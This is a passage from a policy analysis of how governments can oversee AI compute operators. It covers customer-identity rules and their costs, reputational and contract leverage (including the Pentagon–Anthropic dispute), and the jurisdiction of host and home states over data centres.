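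The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure covers a core group of providers. The upper one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census figures, although the department thought most of them didn't resell cloud services. About 99% of those resellers had 500 or fewer employees. The department noted that four large providers dominated the market, but it couldn't say how many small ones there were.

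The department estimated that the total yearly cost would be between $270,672 and $171.7 million, or roughly $11,000 to $93,000 per affected company. These are low and high estimates for the whole industry, and it gave no separate figures for large and small firms. It assumed that designing a programme would take 80 hours at any company.

| Task | Department's estimate per company |
|---|---|
| Learning about the rule (once) | $1,806 |
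| Designing the programme (once) | $9,440 |
| Checking each new account | $39 |
| Updating the programme (yearly) | $4,872 to $39,624 |
| Certifying compliance (yearly) | $1,729 to $3,617 |

These estimates have the same structure as the fixed-cost model. The first two items total $11,246, which in the first year adds $112 to the cost of each check for a provider with 100 new accounts and $11 for one with 1,000.

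The industry thought the department's figures were far too low. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized companies such as web hosts and data centres, cited one member's estimate that setting up a programme would take a smaller firm at least a year of engineering work and cost upwards of $1 million, over 100 times the department's estimate of the design cost. Most providers had built their sign-up systems to take payments, not to examine identity documents. The coalition expected large companies to find ways to comply eventually, at great expense, and smaller ones to face much greater legal risk.

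The coalition wanted the department to withdraw the rule, so it had a reason to stress the cost. Its estimate fits a web host with thousands of customers better than a neocloud with a few dozen, which could check its customers by hand. Even if the 2,000-chip operator spent $1 million, that would be about 3% of one year's revenue at $2 per chip-hour, which would be a burden but probably wouldn't put it out of business.

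The department refused to exempt small companies, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. But a company could reduce its costs by adopting another provider's programme, or by seeking an exemption from the identity checks if it could show that it already had good measures against abuse. Regulators can also give small firms more time, as American telecoms regulators did when they set deadlines for adopting technology against phone fraud.

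The proposal has never become a binding rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists it as still under consideration after comments closed in April 2024. The proposal also lost one of its two legal bases when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks came from the other, an order Trump signed in January 2021.

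A narrower rule has since indirectly introduced some customer checks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes export controls that took effect on 19 November 2026. They require a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. An operator therefore has to find out who owns its customers to know whether it needs a licence.

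### Checking only the largest customers

A few months before the Commerce Department published its proposal, Egan and Heim (2023) recommended a more selective scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Operators would check only customers who use enough compute to develop the most capable models. Most customers would fall below that threshold, so the cost of checking would depend mainly on how many very large customers an operator had.

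Under the scheme, the government and industry would first set a threshold in total computing operations and revise it as training methods improved. Operators would then identify customers above the threshold, check for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The government could also order operators to refuse service to particular customers. The Commerce Department would build a team to design and enforce the scheme, and the United States would encourage other countries to adopt similar rules.

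Operators could apply the threshold using their billing records, because multiplying billed chip-hours by the chip's speed gives an estimate of the operations a customer could have performed. This partly answers the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's objection that providers can't see what customers are running. An operator can tell from its bills that a customer has used enough compute to train a very large model, but not whether the customer trained one.

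A usage threshold would spare many small operators without formally exempting them. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Running at 40% of that speed, 2,000 H100s would need about 145 days to reach the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about four years to reach 10²⁶. An operator with 2,000 H100s would therefore rarely have a customer to check if the threshold were 10²⁶.

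A developer could still stay below the threshold by splitting its computing across several operators. Egan and Heim therefore want operators to cooperate with each other and with the government, and they ask for official guidance on how competitors can share information without breaking antitrust law. They also suggest that the scheme might eventually cover companies that use their own chips. Otherwise, Google could train a model in its own data centres without any check, while a developer renting the same number of chips would have to be checked.

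The coalition also doubted that identity checks work. It cited a presidential advisory committee that expected them to do little against foreign hackers, who could buy stolen identities. That objection is stronger for hacking, which may need only a cheap rented server, than for frontier training. A customer spending tens of millions of dollars over several months would find it harder to maintain a false name.

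### Large paper mills and pollution rules

Economies of scale make compliance easier for a large firm, but it may still choose not to comply. The economists Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian compared the two in a 2005 study of air pollution rules at 116 American pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990.

Gray and Shadbegian found that larger paper mills, older mills and mills that made their own pulp were less likely to comply. Once they accounted for the mill's own characteristics, the size of the company that owned it made no significant difference. If cheaper compliance led to better compliance, mills owned by large companies should have complied more often.

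Part of the explanation may be that a large mill has more equipment that can exceed a limit. Suppose each piece has a 99% chance of meeting its limit, independently of the rest. A mill with ten pieces would comply fully about 90% of the time, and a mill with a hundred only 37% of the time, even though both are equally careful. A hyperscaler with millions of customers would almost certainly misidentify some of them. A regulator comparing operators should therefore look at the share of checks that fail, weighted by the compute involved, and not just at whether a company has had a violation.

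Gray and Shadbegian also found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. This suggests that inspecting a large company may not be enough to change its behaviour. The study covers only paper mills several decades ago, so it can't be used to predict how cloud companies would respond to customer checks. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a company with a large compliance department will have fewer violations.

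The same legal staff can help a company comply with a rule or avoid it. If a check covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer, a lawyer will see that an investor with 24% may escape it. The coalition pointed out that the 2024 proposal left it unclear when a company that adds its own software to rented capacity stops being a reseller. A company with enough lawyers could design its products to take advantage of that ambiguity.

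Avoidance has economies of scale too. In the earlier example, compliance costs the operator with a million chips $10 million a year. If it can pay lawyers $5 million to find a legal structure that takes it outside the rule, it saves $5 million in the first year and more after that. The operator with 2,000 chips would save only $200,000 a year, so the same advice would not be worth buying. Trebbi and colleagues' wage data don't show whether legal staff worked on compliance or avoidance, because the data are based on job descriptions, not on whether the firm obeyed the rules.

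### When rules concentrate a market

If small firms pay more to comply, a demanding rule can drive some of them out and leave the market more concentrated. Trebbi and colleagues cite Singla (2023), who found that rising regulatory costs make small firms smaller and large firms larger. So while concentration can make a rule easier to enforce, the rule can also increase concentration.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU began enforcing its data protection law, the GDPR, in May 2018, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market's HHI, a measure of concentration, rose by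 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained the most relative to others.

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The effect came from websites choosing which suppliers to keep, and the study doesn't show that compliance costs put small suppliers out of business. A website could be liable for how a supplier handled personal data, so it had a reason to choose companies it expected to comply.

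AI developers might make a similar choice if they feared that a neocloud would lose its licence or have to cut them off. A 17% increase would raise the rough HHI for chip ownership from 1,150 to about 1,350, equivalent to going from almost nine equal-sized firms to just over seven. A change that large is unlikely to happen in a week, because moving a training run is much harder than removing a piece of code from a website, and developers can't easily leave a neocloud while chips are scarce.

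Regulators can limit the effect by lowering the fixed cost, F. They can publish standard software and forms, or let small operators share a compliance programme, as the Commerce Department's proposal would have done. Specialist companies already sell identity checks, which turns part of the fixed cost into a charge per customer, though the operator still has to connect the service to its own systems. Regulators can also exempt firms below a size threshold, but then the rule doesn't cover those firms' chips.

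## What large operators can lose: reputation and government contracts

Besides paying a fine, a company that breaks a rule may lose customers and government contracts, and its share price may fall. The hyperscalers are well known and most of them hold large public contracts, so the prospect of these losses might deter them even though it wouldn't deter a neocloud few people have heard of. How much a company loses depends largely on whom it has harmed.

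### How a reputation deters

Reputation adds a term to the deterrence model. If R is the value of the future business that a company loses when people learn what it did, the company complies when

g < p × (F + R)

The regulator can impose the reputational loss, R, at almost no cost because it only has to publish what it found. Customers, lenders and investors then demand better terms or go elsewhere.

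R is large when people recognise the company's name, when its managers notice the reaction and when customers can leave. Hyperscalers easily meet the first two conditions. A scandal in Google's data centres could hurt its other businesses. All five companies have listed shares, so their managers see how investors react within hours. Many neoclouds are private and have no share price.

The third condition gives less support to the idea that size helps. Large cloud customers build their software around one provider, so they can't leave quickly. A smaller operator, meanwhile, may depend on one well-informed customer. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's share prospectus, so CoreWeave had a strong reason to keep Microsoft's trust, whatever the public thought of it.

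### What investors punish

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) measured R for companies that British financial regulators penalised between 2001 and January 2011. Britain suited the study because its regulators normally said nothing until a case was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. In the United States, news of a case can come out over several years, and private lawsuits often follow, so it is hard to tell which piece of news moved the share price.

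The study started with 341 cases and kept 40, after excluding individuals, unlisted companies, and cases where the news had leaked or other news might have interfered. For each company, it estimated how the shares normally moved with the market, then calculated how far the price departed from that pattern in the three days around the announcement. It subtracted the fine and any compensation from the fall and treated the rest as the loss of reputation.

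That loss averaged 1.41% of the company's value. The average fine was 0.15%, so the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. But the loss differed sharply between companies that had harmed their own customers or investors and companies that had harmed third parties, meaning people who didn't trade with them.

| Average, as a percentage of the company's value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
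|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Change in share value | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Change left after subtracting payments | −2.31 | +0.43 |

The two positive figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues suggest investors may even have been somewhat relieved that the regulator hadn't found anything worse.

Share prices in the first group could have fallen for another reason. If a regulator stops a bank from mis-selling a product, the bank loses future profits from it, so its shares should fall even if its reputation is unharmed. Armour and colleagues therefore compared offences that had clearly made money with offences that hadn't, such as careless handling of customers' data. Share prices fell by similar amounts after both, which points to reputation as the cause.

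Larger companies lost a smaller percentage of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. That finding is shaky, since it disappeared in some checks, such as when the researchers dropped extreme values instead of capping them. Even a 1% fall would cost shareholders $20 billion at a hyperscaler worth $2 trillion. The study includes only companies with listed shares, so it can't show whether private companies care less about their reputations. It also covers only 14 third-party cases.

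Studies of pollution reach a similar conclusion with a larger sample. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American companies' shares fell after news of environmental violations by only about as much as the companies had to pay in legal penalties, which left almost nothing to attribute to reputation. The sample covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with known fines for 148 of them, according to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an investment firm's summary of the research. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the same result and found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases either.

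*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier paper from the same line of research, found no significant relationship between the size of a company and the size of its legal penalty. Lott and colleagues took this as evidence that courts and agencies weren't being lenient to large companies. But a penalty that doesn't grow with the company takes a smaller share of a large company's value, so it may deter large companies less.

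### Customers and third parties in AI

Both results make sense if investors care about future sales. Customers who have been cheated may stop buying from a company, but people living downwind of its factory were not buying from it in the first place.

Many of the harms people fear from advanced AI would fall on third parties. If criminals rent chips to run a cyberattack, the hospital they attack is probably not a customer of the chips' operator. The closest parallel in the British study is a bank that fails to carry out money-laundering checks, which protect third parties, as an operator's customer checks would. Armour and colleagues put such failures in the group where share prices barely moved.

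An operator has a commercial reason to guard its buildings and networks that it doesn't have for refusing a suspicious client who pays on time. If thieves copy a developer's model from a rented data centre, the victim is one of the operator's customers, and other developers will hear about it.

In the British data, companies that harmed customers or investors lost 2.62% of their value in total, including fines and compensation. Those that harmed third parties paid 0.19% of their value in fines and lost nothing more. With the same chance of being caught, fines for third-party offences would have to be roughly 14 times as large to deter equally well. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues likewise argue that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties. They cite the huge fines that banks paid for rigging interest rates and currency markets as a sign that regulators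 had begun to agree.

If third parties can sue an operator and win, the damages also become part of F. But a victim would have to trace an attack to a particular data centre and persuade a court that the operator should have stopped it.

### Responsible Care

Companies sometimes respond to a bad reputation by jointly promising to regulate themselves. The chemical industry did so after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. At the end of the 1980s, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that required its members, including the largest producers, to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public.

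Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results in a 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Using the government's register of toxic emissions, they compared members' factories with those of other chemical companies, allowing for differences in size and type of production. Larger companies and heavier polluters were more likely to belong. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

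In a 2013 study covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. A member that did nothing could still display the Responsible Care logo, and for most of the 1990s no independent party checked its claims. The industry shared one reputation, so each company gained from the others' efforts even if it made none. The association later required outside certification.

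Free-riding was hard to spot even though the members were large and well known, because neighbours and journalists couldn't easily tell a factory that followed the codes from one that ignored them. Having a few large members should make free-riding easier to detect, since everyone can see what the biggest companies are doing, but in this case it wasn't enough.

### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have made similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain which risks from the company's models would be intolerable and how the company would prevent them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't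 keep those risks below the limits they had set.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in spring 2025. All four hyperscalers that had signed met the deadline, while Oracle had not signed. xAI published a draft in February and said a final version would follow within three months, but didn't publish it until August.

Publishing a document is the easiest commitment to check, and companies' record on the other commitments is more disputed. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, several weeks before it published the accompanying safety information. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and the commitments name no one to settle the dispute.

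In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public information to score 16 companies on an earlier set of promises to the White House. The companies earned about half the available points on average, but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose this would have scored badly, so the low figure may reflect secrecy as well as neglect. Secrecy and neglect have the same effect on reputation, though, because customers can't reward precautions they don't know about.

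The latest pledge shows how much coverage a voluntary scheme can lose when one or two large companies stay out. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. Together they own about 35% of the world's AI compute, so the pledge leaves out more chips than all the world's neoclouds hold.

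### Conditions on government contracts

A government is also a customer, and it can refuse to buy from companies that endanger the public even if private customers don't yet care about third parties.

It can do so at several stages. A cloud service first needs a security authorisation, which federal agencies grant through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. More sensitive work needs further approval. Anthropic underwent 18 months of vetting before it received clearance for top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

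A contract can impose conditions on the contractor and require it to pass them on to its suppliers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised defence contractors to check their agreements for clauses on supply-chain risk, since customers further up the chain could tell them to stop using a particular product. The US government has used such clauses against Huawei equipment. Officials can also exclude a company from new contracts, either by suspending it temporarily during an investigation or by debarring it, usually for up to three years. Both exclusions normally apply across the federal government.

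The effect of a contract condition depends on how much of the company it covers. FedRAMP approves individual services, so Google can run a highly secure region for government customers without changing its other data centres. A clause that required customer checks at every site the contractor owned would do much more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the government could in principle reach more than half of the world's AI compute by changing its contracts with these four companies.

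American presidents can set contract conditions by executive order, but the law requires those conditions to be connected to economical and efficient purchasing. Federal courts blocked President Biden's order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19 because they doubted that it met this test. Customer checks that protect the government's own systems would be easier to defend in court than checks meant to stop someone from training a dangerous model.

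### How much the contracts are worth

Federal cloud contracts are large in dollars but make up a small share of a hyperscaler's sales. The best-known is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which the Pentagon awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. It is worth up to $9 billion until 2028, or about $1.6 billion a year. Even if Amazon won all of that work, it would account for less than 1% of the company's cloud revenue at the late-2026 rate.

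No complete figure exists for federal cloud spending, partly because intelligence agencies keep some of theirs secret. Most estimates from the mid-2020s were below $20 billion a year. Amazon's $46 billion in quarterly cloud revenue and 26% market share imply a world market of about $708 billion a year, so $20 billion would be under 3% of it.

Most small operators don't sell to the government, so it can't pressure them by threatening to stop buying. For those that do, a contract could matter far more than to a large operator. The operator with 2,000 chips from the earlier example earns about $35 million a year, and a $10 million government contract would supply more than a quarter of that.

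Hyperscalers stand to lose more than contract revenue. Banks and hospitals may take a security authorisation as a sign of quality. Agencies that start with one cloud tend to stay there, which makes early contracts worth more than their price. In 2025 Amazon offered federal agencies up to $1 billion in credits and other savings, which suggests it wanted the business for more than the immediate profit.

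### Do contractors behave differently?

The best evidence that contract conditions change companies' conduct comes from hiring rules. From 1965, an executive order required federal contractors to take active steps to recruit minorities, and later women. Contractors above a modest size had to write plans with hiring goals for all their workplaces, including those that did no government work. A dedicated agency reviewed the plans and could recommend debarment, though it rarely did.

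Employers became contractors at different times, so Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) could compare workplaces that had just come under the rules with others that hadn't. The rules raised the Black share of employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points after five years, and the share kept rising at a similar pace after a workplace stopped being a contractor. Fidan Ana Kurtulus's 2016 study of more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003 found that Black and Native American workers gained most, and that these gains also outlasted the contracts.

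This persistence is encouraging for using contracts to govern compute. Miller argues that the rules led employers to invest in better ways of assessing applicants, which they had no reason to abandon once the rules no longer applied to them. An operator that had built software to check its customers might likewise keep using it, because it would already have paid the fixed cost.

The comparison has weaknesses. Companies choose when to bid for government work, and those planning to change their hiring anyway might be more willing to accept the rules. Recruiting more widely can also benefit an employer, but turning away a paying customer usually costs an operator money. Kurtulus found that contractors pulled ahead fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s and much more slowly later, when enforcement was weaker. A condition without a statute behind it can also disappear quickly, as this one did when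 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Large contractors rarely lose their place

Federal agencies debar roughly a thousand people and companies in a typical year, and most are individuals or small businesses. In 2002, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, looked at the government's 43 largest contractors. Those companies had paid billions of dollars in fines and settlements since 1990, but only General Electric had been suspended, and its suspension lasted five days.

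Longer exclusions do happen. In 2003, the Air Force suspended three Boeing units for obtaining a competitor's documents. The suspension lasted 20 months, with exceptions for some rocket launches. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM for about a week in 2008. It also suspended BP from late 2012 to March 2014 over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but BP, a major supplier of fuel to the military, kept its existing contracts.

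Part of the reason is that the legal purpose of exclusion is to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish past offences, so a company can escape it by showing that it has reformed. A large company can dismiss the managers responsible and hire a new compliance team, but a ten-person firm can't remove the person responsible if that person is its owner.

The other part is that agencies depend on their suppliers. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for the State and Commerce Departments, among others. A federal review board concluded the next year that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company could have prevented the intrusion. Agencies kept buying from Microsoft because moving millions of employees to different software would have taken years. Microsoft still responded, partly by linking senior executives'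 pay to security. Its response fits the share-price evidence, since the victims were its customers.

Suppliers know the government depends on them, and this gives them influence over contract terms and over the rules themselves, which they can also lobby to change. The Pentagon reduced the problem somewhat in 2022 by choosing four cloud companies instead of the one it had originally planned, but it would still have few alternatives if two of them refused a condition.

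### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its buying power against Anthropic more forcefully than it ever had against an AI company. Anthropic is a developer, not a compute operator. The government also wanted it to remove restrictions on how customers could use its models, whereas a compute regulator would more likely want a company to add them.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked it to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't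 caught up with AI. The department held that a private supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

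Taken literally, that last order could have cut Anthropic off from its computing power. Amazon and Google supply most of its chips, and both are military contractors, so each would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A government could stop any developer that rents from a few large operators in the same way. It would have much less control over a developer that could turn to dozens of neoclouds with no federal contracts.

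The indirect losses were also much larger than the contract. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the dispute. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

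The government still had trouble doing without Anthropic. Hegseth required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. The day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were very close to a deal. By April, according to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

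Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which led to cases in two courts. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also found that the law behind the designation did not let Hegseth ban contractors from all business with the company. The department could still choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way on the second statute, upholding the department's designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. It rejected Anthropic's free-speech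 and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling remains in force, so the government has lost under one statute and, for now, won under the other.

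Other suppliers accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, on its classified networks. According to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, the department said the companies it announced first, before adding Oracle, had agreed to "any lawful use." Anthropic's treatment may have persuaded some of them, but others may never have objected. In February 2025, a year before the ultimatum, Google, for example, had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

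Those agreements also made the threat against Anthropic more believable, because the Pentagon could use other suppliers. Hegseth had told the company in February that he had many other vendors. He could not easily have said the same to Microsoft or Amazon, whose clouds hold the government's data and run other companies' models.

The outcome of the case will affect how contractors respond to future demands. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argues that companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's requests, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a later administration could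 use the same power, or the threat of it, to make operators start or stop checking their customers.

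## Fixed sites and legal presence

Every operator needs buildings, electricity and staff, and a government somewhere has authority over each of them, even if the operator never sells to the government and so isn't bound by contract conditions. The largest operators have the most to lose by leaving, because a big AI site can take years to replace. The control this gives a government depends on whether its authority covers the building, the company or the customer.

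### What holds an operator in place

Unlike land, a large supply of electricity is usually expensive and hard to replace, and few places can offer one. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that in 2030, six large technology companies' data centres will use nearly two-thirds of their electricity in fewer than ten regions, including Virginia, Oregon, Texas and Ireland. Those regions have strong grids, fast fibre networks and favourable policies. The exact share is uncertain because the forecast relies partly on a language model's analysis of company reports and news coverage.

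Officials can visit a site to check that it complies with its permits, and can revoke them if it doesn't. Courts can seize a company's bank accounts and equipment. Local staff can give a government the most leverage. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after officials reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Where a company has its headquarters, courts can order executives to hand over records or stop a service, and punish them for contempt if they refuse.

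The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, illustrates how much a large operator could lose by leaving at short notice. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the site would cost about $32 billion, take around two years to build and need about as much power as Seattle. If the computers make up two-thirds of the cost, an operator that took them along would still abandon about $11 billion of buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. If the computers lose their value evenly over five years, they would lose another $8.5 billion during two years in storage while the operator built a new site. The total loss would be more than $19 billion, minus whatever the empty site sold for.

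A small operator with 2,000 chips has about 250 servers, which fit into a few lorries. The servers need roughly 3 megawatts of power, which many commercial data centres could supply. If complying with a rule would cost more than moving, the operator can move to another jurisdiction.

A site holds in place only the chips already installed there, though. If an operator with all its chips at one site grew as fast as the world's AI compute, about 3.3-fold a year, and put every new chip in another country, the original site would hold about 9% of the operator's chips after two years.

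In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to describe how a company loses bargaining power to a host government after it invests. Before a company builds a mine, it can seek better terms from competing governments. Once the company has spent the money, the host government can raise taxes or tighten the rules. A mining company may build once in a generation, but a hyperscaler is always choosing its next site, so it keeps more of its bargaining power.

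### The building, the company and the customer

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) notes that several governments can claim authority over the same data centre. The host state, where the building stands, relies on the territorial principle of international law. The home state, where the operator has its headquarters, relies on the nationality principle. The users' country may also have a claim.

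| Reach over | Who usually has it | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building | Host state | Entering, counting chips, cutting the power, seizing equipment | Records and control systems kept abroad |
| The company | Home state | Ordering executives to produce records or end a service, even abroad | Chips that foreign companies run |
| The customer | State where the customer lives or trades | Banning purchases, requiring checks, blocking a service | Foreign customers and work done entirely abroad |

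A government can sometimes discipline a company that has left the country because it still has authority over the company's customers. In August 2024, the social network X closed its Brazilian office after refusing court orders to block user accounts. Brazil's Supreme Court had internet providers block the site and took about $3 million from the Brazilian bank accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet service that Elon Musk also controlled. X complied, and the court let it return in October.

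Brazil had leverage over X because X needed its Brazilian users. An operator training a model for an American developer may have no Brazilian customers to lose, so the same measures would have little effect on it. Similarly, the EU's AI Act can keep a model off the European market wherever it was trained, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to enter a data centre in Texas.

### Where the cloud's AI chips are

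*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) reports a census of the cloud regions where nine public cloud companies offer AI chips. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres in one area. The nine companies are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, three Chinese companies and three European ones, and together they have about 70% of the world market.

According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. These regions were in 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to running finished models, not training new ones. Brazil was the only host country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

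Counting regions makes Europe look stronger than it is, because one region may have a few hundred chips and another a hundred thousand. In an earlier census, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the same researchers (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) found in October 2023 that China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22. But most of the Chinese regions relied on a chip from 2017, while eight of the world's nine regions with H100s, then the best chips available, were American. The cloud companies kept the number of chips in each region secret.

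Both censuses also leave out private clusters, such as Meta's, and most neoclouds. They are therefore better evidence of which governments have any cloud AI chips within their borders than of how much frontier compute each could inspect.

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish where the chips are from who owns the data centres. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres owned by domestic companies in the census. The data centres in other host countries belonged to foreign companies.

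### Hosting without control

American companies run much of the computing capacity outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 other countries. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their investment value, and 56% among projects with a reported AI use. Operators from the host country had 11% of the value. Data collection ended in 2024, and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value, so the real shares could be quite different.

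Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about three-quarters of the total, based on either the location of the data center or the nationality of its operator. The figure is rough because it combines a measure of capacity with a measure of investment.

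A host government can send inspectors into an American company's data centre to count the chips. To learn who is renting them, it may need records and administrator accounts that the company controls from Seattle or Mountain View. It can cut power to the data centre, but that would also disrupt local hospitals and businesses that use it. The US government can order the company to act without needing access to the data centre.

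The CLOUD Act of 2018 already lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute* recounts how Microsoft France told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it couldn't guarantee to keep data stored in France from US authorities.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because that was the only practical way to comply, as The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explains. A similar order to an American operator could cut customers off from rented chips abroad.

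Host states have some power over compute operators. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Microsoft had business in India to protect, and the court could give it a specific order.

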